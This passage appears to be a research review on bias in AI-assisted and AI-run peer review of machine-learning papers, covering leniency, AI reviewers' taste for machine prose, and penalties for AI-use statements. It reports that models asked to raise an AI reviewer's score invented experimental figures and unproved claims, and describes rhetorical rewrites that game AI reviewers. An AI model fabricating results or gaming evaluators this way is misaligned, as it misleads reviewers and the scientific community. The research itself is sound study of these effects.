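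The paired comparison doesn't support a half-point effect either. For the 131 AI-assisted papers in the two middle groups, the average extra leniency was almost exactly zero, give or take roughly 0.26 points. So the regression's 0.5 points probably reflect differences between papers, as in the full data. However, 131 papers are too few to rule out a smaller preference.

Human scores may also be an unfair measure of quality. If reviewers mark down machine prose, some AI-assisted papers are in the lowest group because of their wording, not their research. Human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about a full point below human-written papers in that group, but there was almost no difference in the highest group. Reviewers could be punishing machine prose in weak papers, or the weak AI-assisted papers could be worse than a single review could show. Nobody rated the research separately from the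 writing, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Such a penalty would not explain why the paired test found so little, because it would make AI-assisted reviews look more generous toward AI-assisted papers. But it would change the meaning of the quality explanation, because some of the papers counted as weak might be sound research in prose that reviewers disliked.

The study also tested only one AI reviewer, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and the detector looks for the vocabulary of models from that period. Current AI reviewers may respond differently to machine-written prose, and later sections cover tests of newer ones.

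### Whether AI help makes human reviewers more generous

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had already found leniency in AI-assisted reviews. In *The AI Review Lottery*, they ran the commercial detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. They subtracted the detector's error rate on reviews from before ChatGPT and estimated that at least 15.8% were AI-assisted.

The researchers compared an AI-assisted review with a human review of the same paper for 3,357 papers. The AI-assisted review scored the paper 0.14 points higher on average. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. To test whether the gap depended on paper quality, the researchers used another human reviewer's score as a measure of quality. When that reviewer gave the lowest possible score of 1, the AI-assisted review was 0.45 points higher than the paired human review.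 This matches the later finding that leniency is greatest toward weak papers.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, they matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. Both papers in a pair had the same number of reviews and identical scores in all but one. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Near the acceptance threshold, where the matching human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, and papers without such a review had an acceptance rate of 73.6%. The difference near the threshold had a p-value of 0.024, but this was one of seven score ranges tested, so its exact size is uncertain. The published version, by Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), also uses open-source detectors and reports the same main figures.

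This study measured leniency rather than favoritism, because it did not identify which papers contained machine text. It also could not show that AI made the reviewers generous, because reviewers who put little effort into a review may be more likely both to use AI and to give a safe score.

An experiment can separate these explanations. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging the work. On 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale of 1 to 6 (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071).

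This result is better evidence about the policies than about AI use, because many reviewers ignored the rules. The detector Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so AI use differed by only about 13 percentage points. If AI help raised a score by 0.3 points, the group averages would differ by 0.13 × 0.3 = 0.04 points, well within the interval. The experiment can rule out only effects larger than about half a point. In the survey that followed, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported using one in a way the policy did not allow.

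Sharma and colleagues had warned that ICML's system, which considers authors' and reviewers' preferences about AI, could let in more weak AI-assisted papers. In another part of the experiment, the organizers randomly moved 10% of the papers whose authors accepted AI use to reviewers who were banned from using it. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for these papers and 26.5% for the rest. The policy had little effect on acceptance overall, but this comparison did not separate AI-assisted papers from human ones.

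AI may also influence the final decision through the area chair's report. Sharma's group found signs of substantial AI use in up to 49% of these reports at ICLR 2025. Given the same review scores, papers with an AI-assisted report had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. The chairs do not seem to have just copied a model's verdict, since GPT-4o accepted 19.1% of 230 papers when given their reviews, whereas the chairs had accepted 46.5%. AI-assisted reports may be more common for accepted papers because a chair can let a model summarize favorable reviews but has to argue for a rejection themselves.

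### How common machine text has become

The share of reviews with machine text has grown quickly, although the figures depend on the detector and on what it counts:

| Conference | Reviews counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted, according to GPTZero | at least 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted, according to word frequencies | 15.5% |
| ICLR 2025 | AI-assisted, according to word frequencies | 26.7% |
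| ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated, according to Pangram | 21% |
| ICML 2026, AI banned | Not fully human-written, according to Pangram | 48% |
| ICML 2026, limited AI use allowed | Not fully human-written, according to Pangram | 63% |

The ICLR 2026 figure comes from Emi (2025), *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, an analysis by the company that sells the detector. It classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's method with a new detector on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's method labeled 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, while the new detector labeled only 5%. Their estimates of how many reviews involved any AI were closer, at 56% and 66%. The two methods therefore differ mostly on whether a model wrote a review or reworded it.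 This matters here because a model is likely to have influenced the score only if it wrote the review.

Other evidence suggests that Pangram's label for fully AI-generated reviews is fairly reliable. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases at ICLR 2026 in which authors accused a reviewer of submitting an AI-generated review. Pangram had independently flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. However, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that Pangram also flagged about 3% of human reviews that a model had only polished. Many older tools do worse. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 open-source detectors and found that most could not reliably identify individual AI-written reviews without also flagging human-written ones. ICLR ran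 two detectors on every 2026 review and alerted area chairs only when both labeled a review entirely AI-generated.

Machine text is less common in papers than in reviews, but it is increasing there too. As noted earlier, 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions were more than half AI text. NeurIPS (2026) reports much higher figures for submissions a few months later. In samples from its datasets track, the share of papers with AI text in at least half of their passages rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results. These figures are based on passages of about 250 to 350 words, and a flagged passage may be only partly machine-written. With passages of about 100 words, Pangram flagged every passage in 2.2% of position papers.

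The averages at ICLR 2026 resembled those in Sharma's data. Emi found that scores were lower for papers with more AI text and higher in reviews with more AI text. The first result doesn't conflict with earlier findings that models prefer their own writing, although Emi presents it as the opposite. The lower scores are averages across all reviewers, and Emi did not report separately how AI-generated reviews scored AI-heavy papers.

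That comparison would be more informative with the 2026 data than it was in Sharma's study. About 1,700 of the 2026 submissions were more than half AI text, while the earlier paired analysis had 405 AI-assisted papers. If most of the 1,700 had both kinds of review, the margin of error would fall below 0.1 points. ICLR also reset all 2026 scores to their pre-discussion values after someone leaked authors' and reviewers' identities. Those scores would show how generous each reviewer was before seeing the others' opinions.

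## The same papers before and after a machine rewrite

Studies of real conference reviews compare different papers, so score differences may reflect the research itself. A rewriting experiment avoids this problem by having an AI reviewer score the same paper before and after a language model rewords it.

A higher score from an AI reviewer after a rewrite doesn't by itself show favoritism, because people might also prefer the new wording. In the full-paper experiments below, people did not score the rewrites, so the evidence about human readers comes from tests on abstracts.

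### Sixty papers rewritten by two GPT models

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper that argues against automated reviewing, Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, using four versions of the instructions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the papers before and after rewriting, giving 24 combinations of instructions, rewriter and reviewer.

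On average, the rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10. The gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. Luck probably inflated the gains of rejected papers in the simulated conference, but that effect can't explain the average gain here because the 60 papers were a random sample.

AI reviewers score strong and weak papers closer together than human reviewers do. Human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.5 points above rejected ones, while the Fichtl group's figures imply a gap of only 0.88 points for GPT-5. A gain of 0.45 is about half of GPT-5's gap but less than a third of the human one.

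The rewritten papers also became more alike. Baumann's team converted each abstract and introduction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and wording, and compared the embeddings in pairs. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. Similarity would rise if the models pulled every paper toward their own usual style, and text in that style should be more predictable to them. But the researchers did not measure perplexity or test whether the papers that moved furthest toward the common style gained the most, so the result supports the familiarity explanation only indirectly.

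### Changes beyond the wording

The rewriting model was given both the paper and an earlier AI review, including the score and criticisms, and was asked to raise that score. Part of the gain may therefore come from addressing those criticisms, for example by explaining a step criticized as unclear. Human authors do the same when they revise, and reviewers are right to give them credit for it.

Other changes should not have raised a paper's score. The team inspected five of the papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the edits were stylistic, but one paper now had an extra experiment with invented accuracy figures, another had new theoretical claims without proofs, and a third had a section of generic answers to the reviewer's questions. In these three papers, the rewrite changed the research the reviewer saw as well as the writing. Papers with large gains may not be typical, but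 they contribute the most to the average. Leaving out every paper with new claims would show how much of the 0.45-point average gain depends on them.

Baumann and colleagues counted hedging and emphasis words to show that the edits were mostly cosmetic. On average, the models added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", to each paper and removed 29. They added 34 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The net increases of about 23 and 11 words are small for a full-length paper, and they give little information about the rest of the text.

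The hedging words are also unlikely to have raised the scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR 2026 papers in a more or a less confident tone without changing the content. The less confident versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and all six AI reviewers gave them lower scores. If hedging also lowered scores in Baumann's experiment, something else in the rewrites more than made up for it, possibly the emphasis, the answers to criticism or the invented material.

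### Whether GPT reviewers favor GPT's wording

The two GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This is consistent with self-preference, as Baumann and colleagues say, but GPT reviewers may instead respond more to any rewrite. The design can't separate the two explanations because, as in the simulated conference, the machine text came from only one model family. Separating them would require a Claude model to rewrite the papers too. The starting scores don't settle the question either. GPT-5.1 gave the original papers an average of 7.3 and Claude gave them 6.1, so GPT-5.1's scores had less room to rise.

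All three reviewers, including GPT-5.1 itself, rewarded GPT-5.4's rewrites more than GPT-5.1's. This counts against a strict preference by models for their own rewrites.

A later experiment has the missing rewriter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers, chosen to cover the range of human scores evenly. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation, such as how assertively the paper described its novelty. There were six aspects, and the models pushed each one in two opposite directions. The table gives the average gains from the six "positive" directions, in which the prose became more assertive, explicit or sophisticated. The first two columns of numbers are for standard review instructions, and the last two compare the rewriters under standard and strict instructions:

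| Reviewer | GPT-5.5's rewrites | Opus 4.8's rewrites | Opus's lead | Opus's lead, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.092 | +0.165 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.167 | +0.331 | 0.164 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.276 | +0.354 | 0.078 | 0.153 |
| Average of all five reviewers | +0.084 | +0.189 | 0.105 | 0.109 |

The other two reviewers were Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 gave larger gains to Claude Opus's rewrites than to its own. This doesn't rule out self-preference, because Opus may be the better rewriter. But if GPT reviewers favored GPT's wording, Opus's lead should be smaller with them than with the other reviewers. Under standard instructions, its lead was slightly larger with the two GPT reviewers (0.119 points) than with the other three (0.096). Under strict instructions, it was smaller with the GPT reviewers (0.056) than with the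 others (0.144). The implied preference for GPT's wording is −0.02 points under standard instructions and +0.09 under strict ones, or about 0.03 on average. This may be too high, because one of the other three reviewers was a Claude model that might have favored Opus.

The reviewers differed much more. When the rewriting pushed the same six aspects in the opposite direction, Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by 0.36 points for GPT-5.5's versions and 0.29 for Opus's. None of the other four reviewers lowered its average by more than 0.19 for either rewriter. Sonnet also scored papers 0.05 points lower after Opus had framed their findings more broadly, a change that raised the other four reviewers' scores. These models are newer than the ones Baumann's team tested, but the results make it plausible that Claude gained less in the earlier experiment because it responds differently to rewriting,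 whichever model does it.

### Confident claims and sophisticated prose

Reviewers in the crossed experiment responded mainly to how a paper presented its claims. Averaged over both rewriters, all reviewers and both sets of instructions, emphasizing the reported results more raised scores by 0.29 points, and emphasizing them less lowered scores by 0.30. Describing novelty more assertively raised scores by 0.19, and describing it more cautiously lowered them by 0.35. Vocabulary and sentence structure hardly mattered. More sophisticated prose raised scores by 0.02 and simpler prose by 0.01.

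*Style over Substance?* had similar results. Besides changing how confident the papers sounded, the study used Claude Opus 5 to produce versions with features of native and non-native academic English, such as a wider or narrower vocabulary. The difference between these versions had a much smaller effect than confidence did, and the effect varied by model. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording only the abstract raised the AI ratings of some of its 100 papers.

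Once a paper is readable, AI reviewers seem to give it little extra credit for fluent, correct prose and more for a confident tone. But neither experiment tested bad prose. Every version in *Style over Substance?* was grammatical and fit for publication, so clumsy writing may still lower a paper's score.

The rewrites in *Style over Substance?* also changed tone by unequal amounts. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedging words per thousand, up from 1.5 in the originals, while the more confident versions raised the number of words expressing certainty only from 1.9 to 3.2. If AI reviewers marked the less confident versions down heavily and rewarded the more confident ones only slightly or inconsistently, that would not prove that they dislike caution more than they like confidence.

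### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

A higher score after a rewrite is a fault only if the rewrite did not improve the paper. Conferences ask reviewers to consider clarity, and a reader who understands a method better may have good reason to judge it more favorably. On this view, the AI reviewers in the rewriting experiments were rewarding clarity, as reviewers are supposed to do.

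Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable, but point out that their rewriting had no human oversight, added no experiments and was aimed at the AI reviewer's preferences. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, so those who submit such a rewrite unchecked could commit plagiarism or misconduct. Even if each paper became clearer, papers would become more alike, and the AI reviewer's preferences would shape how researchers write.

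These are good reasons to object to the practice, but most of them don't bear on whether the higher scores were deserved. If an author checked a rewrite line by line and removed every invented claim, the oversight problem would be gone, but the AI reviewer might still add the same 0.45 points. The loss of variety harms the field whether or not any single paper has improved. Only the argument about the reviewer's preferences concerns the score itself, and it holds only if those preferences differ from what a good human reviewer would want.

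Ratings of separate qualities are more useful here, because if rewriting only made papers clearer, most of the gain should be in clarity or presentation. In the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Opus as rewriters, changes in the overall score showed up mainly in the contribution ratings or mainly in the soundness ratings, depending on the reviewer. Some change in soundness ratings is legitimate, because rewording can make a sound experiment easier to recognize even though it doesn't make the experiment sounder. But that explanation is weak when the rewrite only gives existing results more emphasis.

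The decisive test would be to have experts score the original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, but Baumann's team did not do this. Their appendix includes a review of their manuscript by GPT-5.1, which listed the missing human evaluation among the weaknesses.

### Human readers and machine-written abstracts

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, ran a similar test on abstracts. They took 150 machine learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to make two new versions of each abstract, one by editing the human abstract and the other by writing a new one from the rest of the paper. Sixty-nine readers with a background in machine learning or statistics, most of whom had a doctorate or were working toward one, each compared the three versions for three papers. The researchers told about half of the readers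 where each version came from.

Overall, readers chose the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the other two 27% or 28% of the time. But the preference came from readers who knew the sources, who chose the edited version 55% of the time. Readers who didn't know the sources showed no significant preference. The published figures imply that they chose the edited abstract about 34% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. They also guessed the source correctly in only 35 of 98 cases.

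With 98 choices by 33 people, the margin of error is at least nine percentage points, so blind readers could still have modestly preferred the edited version. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than the models in the rewriting experiments. Knowing that AI helped may change a reader's verdict, in this case in favor of text that a human wrote and a model edited.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger model, GPT-4o, in a mock conference. They recruited 297 people with computer science training as authors and gave each of them three abstracts of published papers to improve. Some authors started from the original human abstracts and others from abstracts by GPT-4o. Three of 159 reviewers then compared each of the 891 edited abstracts with the published original, without knowing how it had begun, and decided by majority whether to accept it. The acceptance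 rates were:

| What the authors knew | Started from a human abstract | Started from a machine abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| The source | 73.6% | 77.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. When authors did not know the source, machine drafts did 2.4 percentage points worse, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The test can't show how reviewers would have judged GPT-4o's unedited abstracts, because a person could edit every one first. But the edits to machine drafts were fairly light, averaging about 245 characters when authors didn't know the source, so much of the machine wording probably survived.

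Authors in this experiment who did not know the source of the abstracts rated the machine ones more readable, giving them an average of 73 out of 100 compared with 68 for the human ones. Yet abstracts that started from the machine text were not accepted more often. The research assistants in the experiment by Laurito's group did prefer GPT-4's abstracts, but they had more varied backgrounds and saw the machine abstracts unedited. People may therefore slightly prefer machine prose when they have little else to judge by, but people with relevant training show no clear preference for it.

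A third study found a large difference between human and AI reviewers, but it did not compare versions of the same research. In *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 ChatGPT abstracts, describing studies that never took place, with the submissions for a 2023 conference on judgment and decision-making. The reviewers were 217 researchers, and GPT-4 rated the same abstracts. On a scale of 0 to 10 for research quality, the human reviewers rated real submissions 2.79 points higher than the invented ones. GPT-4 rated them only 0.12 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

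The favoritism calculation used earlier gives 2.79 − 0.12 = 2.67 points, which is very large on this scale. But GPT-4 rated the machine abstracts about as high as the human ones, which rating compression could explain without any preference for machine text. The human reviewers knew that one of their four abstracts was by a model, and they rated the invented abstracts as much more likely to be machine-written, so some may have marked an abstract down because they suspected a model wrote it. The models date from 2023, and the study is better evidence of whether AI reviewers notice thin or invented research than of which wording they prefer.

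### Whether reviewers' taste for complex words has changed

Human taste in prose may be changing now that models can easily produce elaborate writing. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, looked for such a change in 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. Zheng measured complexity by how heavily each abstract used long words, excluding the field's technical terms.

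A falling reward for complex words could mean that reviewers had changed or that the papers had. To tell these apart, Zheng used 81,850 AI reviews of the same years' submissions, all generated in early 2025 by one model family with one prompt. Because that AI reviewer had not changed between the 2018 papers and the 2025 papers, any shift in what it rewarded had to come from the papers. The results show how many standard deviations a score rose for each standard deviation of added complexity:

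| Reviewer | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | +0.142 | −0.015 |
| Fixed AI reviewer | +0.080 | +0.082 |

Human reviewers stopped rewarding complex words, while the AI reviewer rewarded them as much as before. Over the same years, the average complexity of the abstracts rose by about a third, most steeply after 2023. Zheng concludes that human reviewers stopped trusting complex words as a sign of effort once they became easy to produce, and warns that AI reviewers modeled on older human judgments will keep rewarding them.

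Another explanation is that complex wording may have signaled careful authors before 2023 and heavy use of AI afterward. Sharma's group found that human reviewers score AI-assisted papers about a point lower than others, and that GPT-4o barely separated good papers from bad ones. If the AI reviewer in Zheng's study was similarly insensitive to quality, it would have missed a decline in papers with elaborate abstracts, while human scores would have changed because of that decline. Zheng's method assumes that changes in the papers do not move human and AI scores in opposite directions. A test with 40 randomly chosen word lists found no general drift between the two, but random words would not reveal a problem specific to the vocabulary that language models favor.

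Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, report a similar contrast outside machine learning. In their earlier study of more than 99,000 journal articles from the UK's national research assessment, the complexity of an abstract was more closely associated with ChatGPT's scores than with expert scores in many fields. Most of the expert scores were department averages, which would weaken any link with a single abstract, but scores for individual articles in health and life sciences gave similar results.

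These are correlations, and the rewriting experiment with six aspects of presentation suggests that complex words are not the cause, since AI scores hardly moved when GPT-5.5 and Opus made the same papers more complex. An AI reviewer may instead give higher scores for something that tends to accompany complex wording, such as assertive claims. The difference is also modest. If ICLR scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a machine-written paper one standard deviation above average in complexity would gain about (0.082 + 0.015) × 1.5 ≈ 0.15 points from the fixed AI reviewer relative to human reviewers in 2025.

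### How much of the gap wording can explain

Wording alone can plausibly raise an AI reviewer's score by about 0.15 to 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Changing one aspect of the presentation at a time raised scores by an average of 0.16 points, close to the lower figure. The upper figure is the gain Li and colleagues saw when a model polished 40% of the text in their simulated conference, though some of that gain may be due to chance. The 0.45-point gain in Baumann's experiment is better read as the effect of a complete machine revision, which also answered criticism and invented some content. Changing several aspects of the presentation together does not reliably raise scores further. When the rewriters changed all six at once, scores rose substantially with Opus but hardly at all with GPT-5.5.

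A gain of this size could account for most or all of the gap in the simulated conference, where current AI reviewers scored machine-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points above human-written ones. But wording may not have caused that gap. The machine-written papers also had invented results and more positive topics, and nobody has checked whether models that draft papers from scratch use the same assertive style as models that rewrite them to score well. Any effect of wording on the gap should shrink as more human authors use AI to edit their papers, because the two groups' prose will differ less.

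In the two tests that kept the underlying research the same, human readers who didn't know which text was machine-written rated machine wording little or no higher than human wording. This suggests that much of the increase in AI reviewers' scores for machine-written text is undeserved. But those tests used short abstracts and older models, and their margins of error are too wide to rule out a real improvement. Clear writing may also help an expert reading a whole paper more than one reading 200 words.

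## What happens when a paper states that AI wrote it

In the rewriting experiments, nobody told the AI reviewers that a model had revised the text. But every ICLR 2027 submission must contain an AI-use statement describing what the authors used AI for, and an AI reviewer that reads the paper will read the statement too. To measure the statement's effect, Leysen and colleagues changed it and left the rest of the paper alone.

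### One section replaced in 150 papers

ICLR asks authors to report AI use in the submission form and in a section of the paper. It requires them to disclose AI help with 12 tasks, including refining hypotheses, implementing methods and translation. It only recommends disclosure for another 16, such as making figures or searching the literature. Reviewers, who can't see the authors' names, can read this section.

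In each of the 150 submissions, the researchers kept the section's heading and replaced its text. There were six basic statements:

| Statement | What the AI did, according to the statement |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Writing | Checked grammar and polished the text |
| Code | Wrote and revised experimental code, edited the text |
| Research help | Gave feedback on the design, implemented methods, helped interpret results |
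| Agent | Planned and ran the experiments, analyzed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step |
| AI author | Everything, from the ideas to the text |

Three more versions of the Agent statement named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the agent.

The versions of a paper differed only in the statement, so differences in prose, topic or quality could not affect the comparison. The No AI statement was probably false for all 150 papers, since none of the original statements said that no AI was used. The comparison is still valid because any machine-written prose in a paper was the same in every version.

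Five of the six AI reviewers were language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. In one setting they gave only ratings, and in the other they wrote a review before rating. The sixth reviewer, Jev, outputs only a probability for each possible rating, and the researchers used the most likely rating as its score. Each reviewer gave two scores to every version it received. To save money, the researchers gave Sonnet and Argon only the No AI, Writing, Agent and AI author versions.

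### How much the scores fell

Every reviewer gave lower average scores when the statement said that AI had done everything. The table shows the change from the No AI version, on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10:

| Reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after writing a review | AI author, rating only | AI author, after writing a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | – | −2.42 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
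| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

All the drops for the AI author statement are statistically significant. The drops for the Agent statement are significant for Jev, Sonnet and Argon, but not for the other three reviewers. The statements about writing, code and research help had no significant effect on any reviewer that received them. Their average effects ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and the confidence intervals rule out drops of more than 0.21 points.

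The reviewers seem to penalize different things. Argon lowered its ratings almost as much when a paper stated that an AI ran the experiments under supervision as when it stated that an AI did everything. Jev and Flash lowered theirs sharply only when no human had a part in the work. Flash's average rating fell from about 8 (accept) to about 4 (borderline reject), but by only half a point when it wrote a review before rating. Writing about the paper's content may have weakened the statement's effect, although Pro's drop was no smaller after a written review.

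Naming the agent also mattered for some reviewers. In nearly every comparison, naming ChatGPT hurt the paper more than naming Claude or Gemini. None of the reviewers came from OpenAI, so this could be a bias against a rival, but the two Gemini models were not consistently more lenient when the statement named Gemini. In an older experiment, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) swapped the names on texts by three models and found that the "Gemini" label lowered preferences instead. Preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% under their true label to 18% under the Gemini label. A model's reputation with AI judges may therefore change from one generation to the next.

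### From a lower score to a rejection

A drop of 0.2 points matters to an author only if it changes the decision. Leysen's group simulated a conference with a single AI reviewer that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of papers, or 41 of the 150, to match ICLR's acceptance rate for 2026. At first, all papers carry the No AI statement and are ranked by one of their two reviews. Then one accepted paper at a time switches to the Agent statement and takes its score from a review of that version. It loses its place if the new score puts it below the best rejected paper. Ties are broken at random.

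Some papers near the cutoff would lose their place anyway, because an AI reviewer does not always give the same paper the same score. As a control, the researchers judged each accepted paper again by its *other* No AI review and counted how many failed. They then subtracted this share from the share that failed with the Agent statement:

| Reviewer | Average drop in score | Extra accepted papers rejected | 95% interval |
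|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.11 | 13 points | 4 to 23 |
| Sonnet, rating only | 0.19 | 18 points | 7 to 33 |
| Sonnet, after a review | 0.13 | 10 points | 1 to 21 |
| Argon, rating only | 0.48 | 16 points | 8 to 24 |
| Argon, after a review | 0.32 | 8 points | 2 to 14 |

These results all remain significant after correction for multiple tests, except Sonnet's result after a review. They range from 8 to 18 percentage points, or about three to seven of the 41 accepted papers. For Haiku, Flash and Pro, the extra share was at most 4 percentage points and never significant.

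The average drop is a poor guide to the number of rejections. Sonnet's drop was less than half of Argon's, but about as many papers lost their place. With ratings alone, Sonnet lowered its rating for only 20 of the 150 papers and raised it for two, so the harm fell on a few papers. The number of rejections also depends on how finely a reviewer grades. Jev's probabilities can be averaged into a score that falls between the steps of the form, and this average dropped for 144 papers, by 0.44 points overall. Many accepted papers were just above the cutoff on this finer scale, so the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 77 percentage points higher with the Agent statement than with a second review alone.

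The effect would be smaller at a real conference. If Argon were one of four reviewers and the others ignored the statement, its 0.48-point drop would lower the paper's average score by 0.12 points. The simulation also lets only one paper disclose that an agent wrote it. If every paper did so and lost the same number of points, the ranking would not change, but these reviewers lower some papers' scores more than others.

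### What the reviewers may have reacted to

The experiment used only one wording for each level of AI use, so its results can't show which part of a statement lowered the score. For example, the AI author statement lacks the closing promise that the authors take responsibility for the content, which all the other statements of AI use include. A reviewer might object to that omission as much as to the AI authorship.

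The Agent statement is also blunter than most real ones. It says outright that the AI planned and ran the experiments and did the analysis and drafting. Leysen's team modeled it on one or a few of the 24 real statements at that level, but most of the 24 said that AI "assisted" or "helped", and they usually mentioned one or two such tasks. A typical real statement might therefore hurt a paper less. The language models also ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning could make their reviews either fairer or more sensitive to the statement.

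Leysen and colleagues consider the penalty a bias even if doubts about AI-run experiments are reasonable. They argue that a reviewer with doubts should examine the evidence, code and data, and that nobody marks a paper down because a master's student collected the data. This is persuasive when the reviewer can check the work. But a reviewer that has only the PDF can't tell whether an agent misreported a result, and if agents do so more often than people, a paper's statement that AI wrote it is relevant evidence. Nobody has measured how reliable papers with such statements are, so there is no basis for saying that the 0.48-point penalty is too large or that there should be no penalty.

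### Changing only the name of the author

Experiments on other kinds of text have also changed the stated author and nothing else. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen AI models and 556 people chose the passage that better fit the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's:

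| Label on the passages | AI judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 55% |
| Correct | 30% | 48% |
| Swapped | 64% | 62% |

Swapping the labels changed the AI judges' preferences by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the AI judges, so Queneau's fame does not explain their shift.

The effect can be much smaller when judges give scores instead of choosing. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one line to a human-written news article, saying that AI tools had helped create it. Two small models lowered their ratings by 0.11 and 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and human readers also rated the article lower. The experiment on papers found that statements about AI assistance did not lower scores, but a drop of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.19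 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is just small enough for that experiment to have missed.

Authorship labels sometimes sway people more than AI judges. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three language models evaluated comments that contained logical fallacies. People trusted the comments more when the label named a human author, while the models' ratings stayed comparatively stable. Labels may have more influence on ratings of literary style, where judges rely on taste, than on ratings of logic, where they can check for fallacies. Overall ratings of a paper probably fall somewhere in between.

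### Machine prose and machine authors

An AI reviewer can prefer machine-written text without preferring machine authors. In the simulated conference described earlier, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored machine-written papers 0.14 points above human-written ones without being told who had written them. In the experiment with AI-use statements, it took off 0.42 to 0.47 points when a paper declared an AI author. If these effects simply added up, a machine-written paper would score 0.14 points above its human-written counterpart without such a declaration and about 0.3 points below it with one. This sum is only an illustration, because the two experiments used different papers and instructions, and invented results may have caused the 0.14-point gap in the first.

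Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether AI judges favor their own family's prose and whether naming a model as the author changes their scores. Three models wrote 90 short texts, and three judges from the same companies rated the writing from 0 to 10. The only information about the author was a filename, such as "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". When the filename named no author, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its general severity and the other judges' scores. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than expected, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. All three judges, including the two that favored their own family's prose, scored a text 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's.

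The label's effect varied widely between texts. In an earlier round with four texts Popov had written himself, Sonnet on average scored the versions with a model's name higher than the others. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the document, so a conference can't assume that a penalty measured on one set of papers will hold for another.

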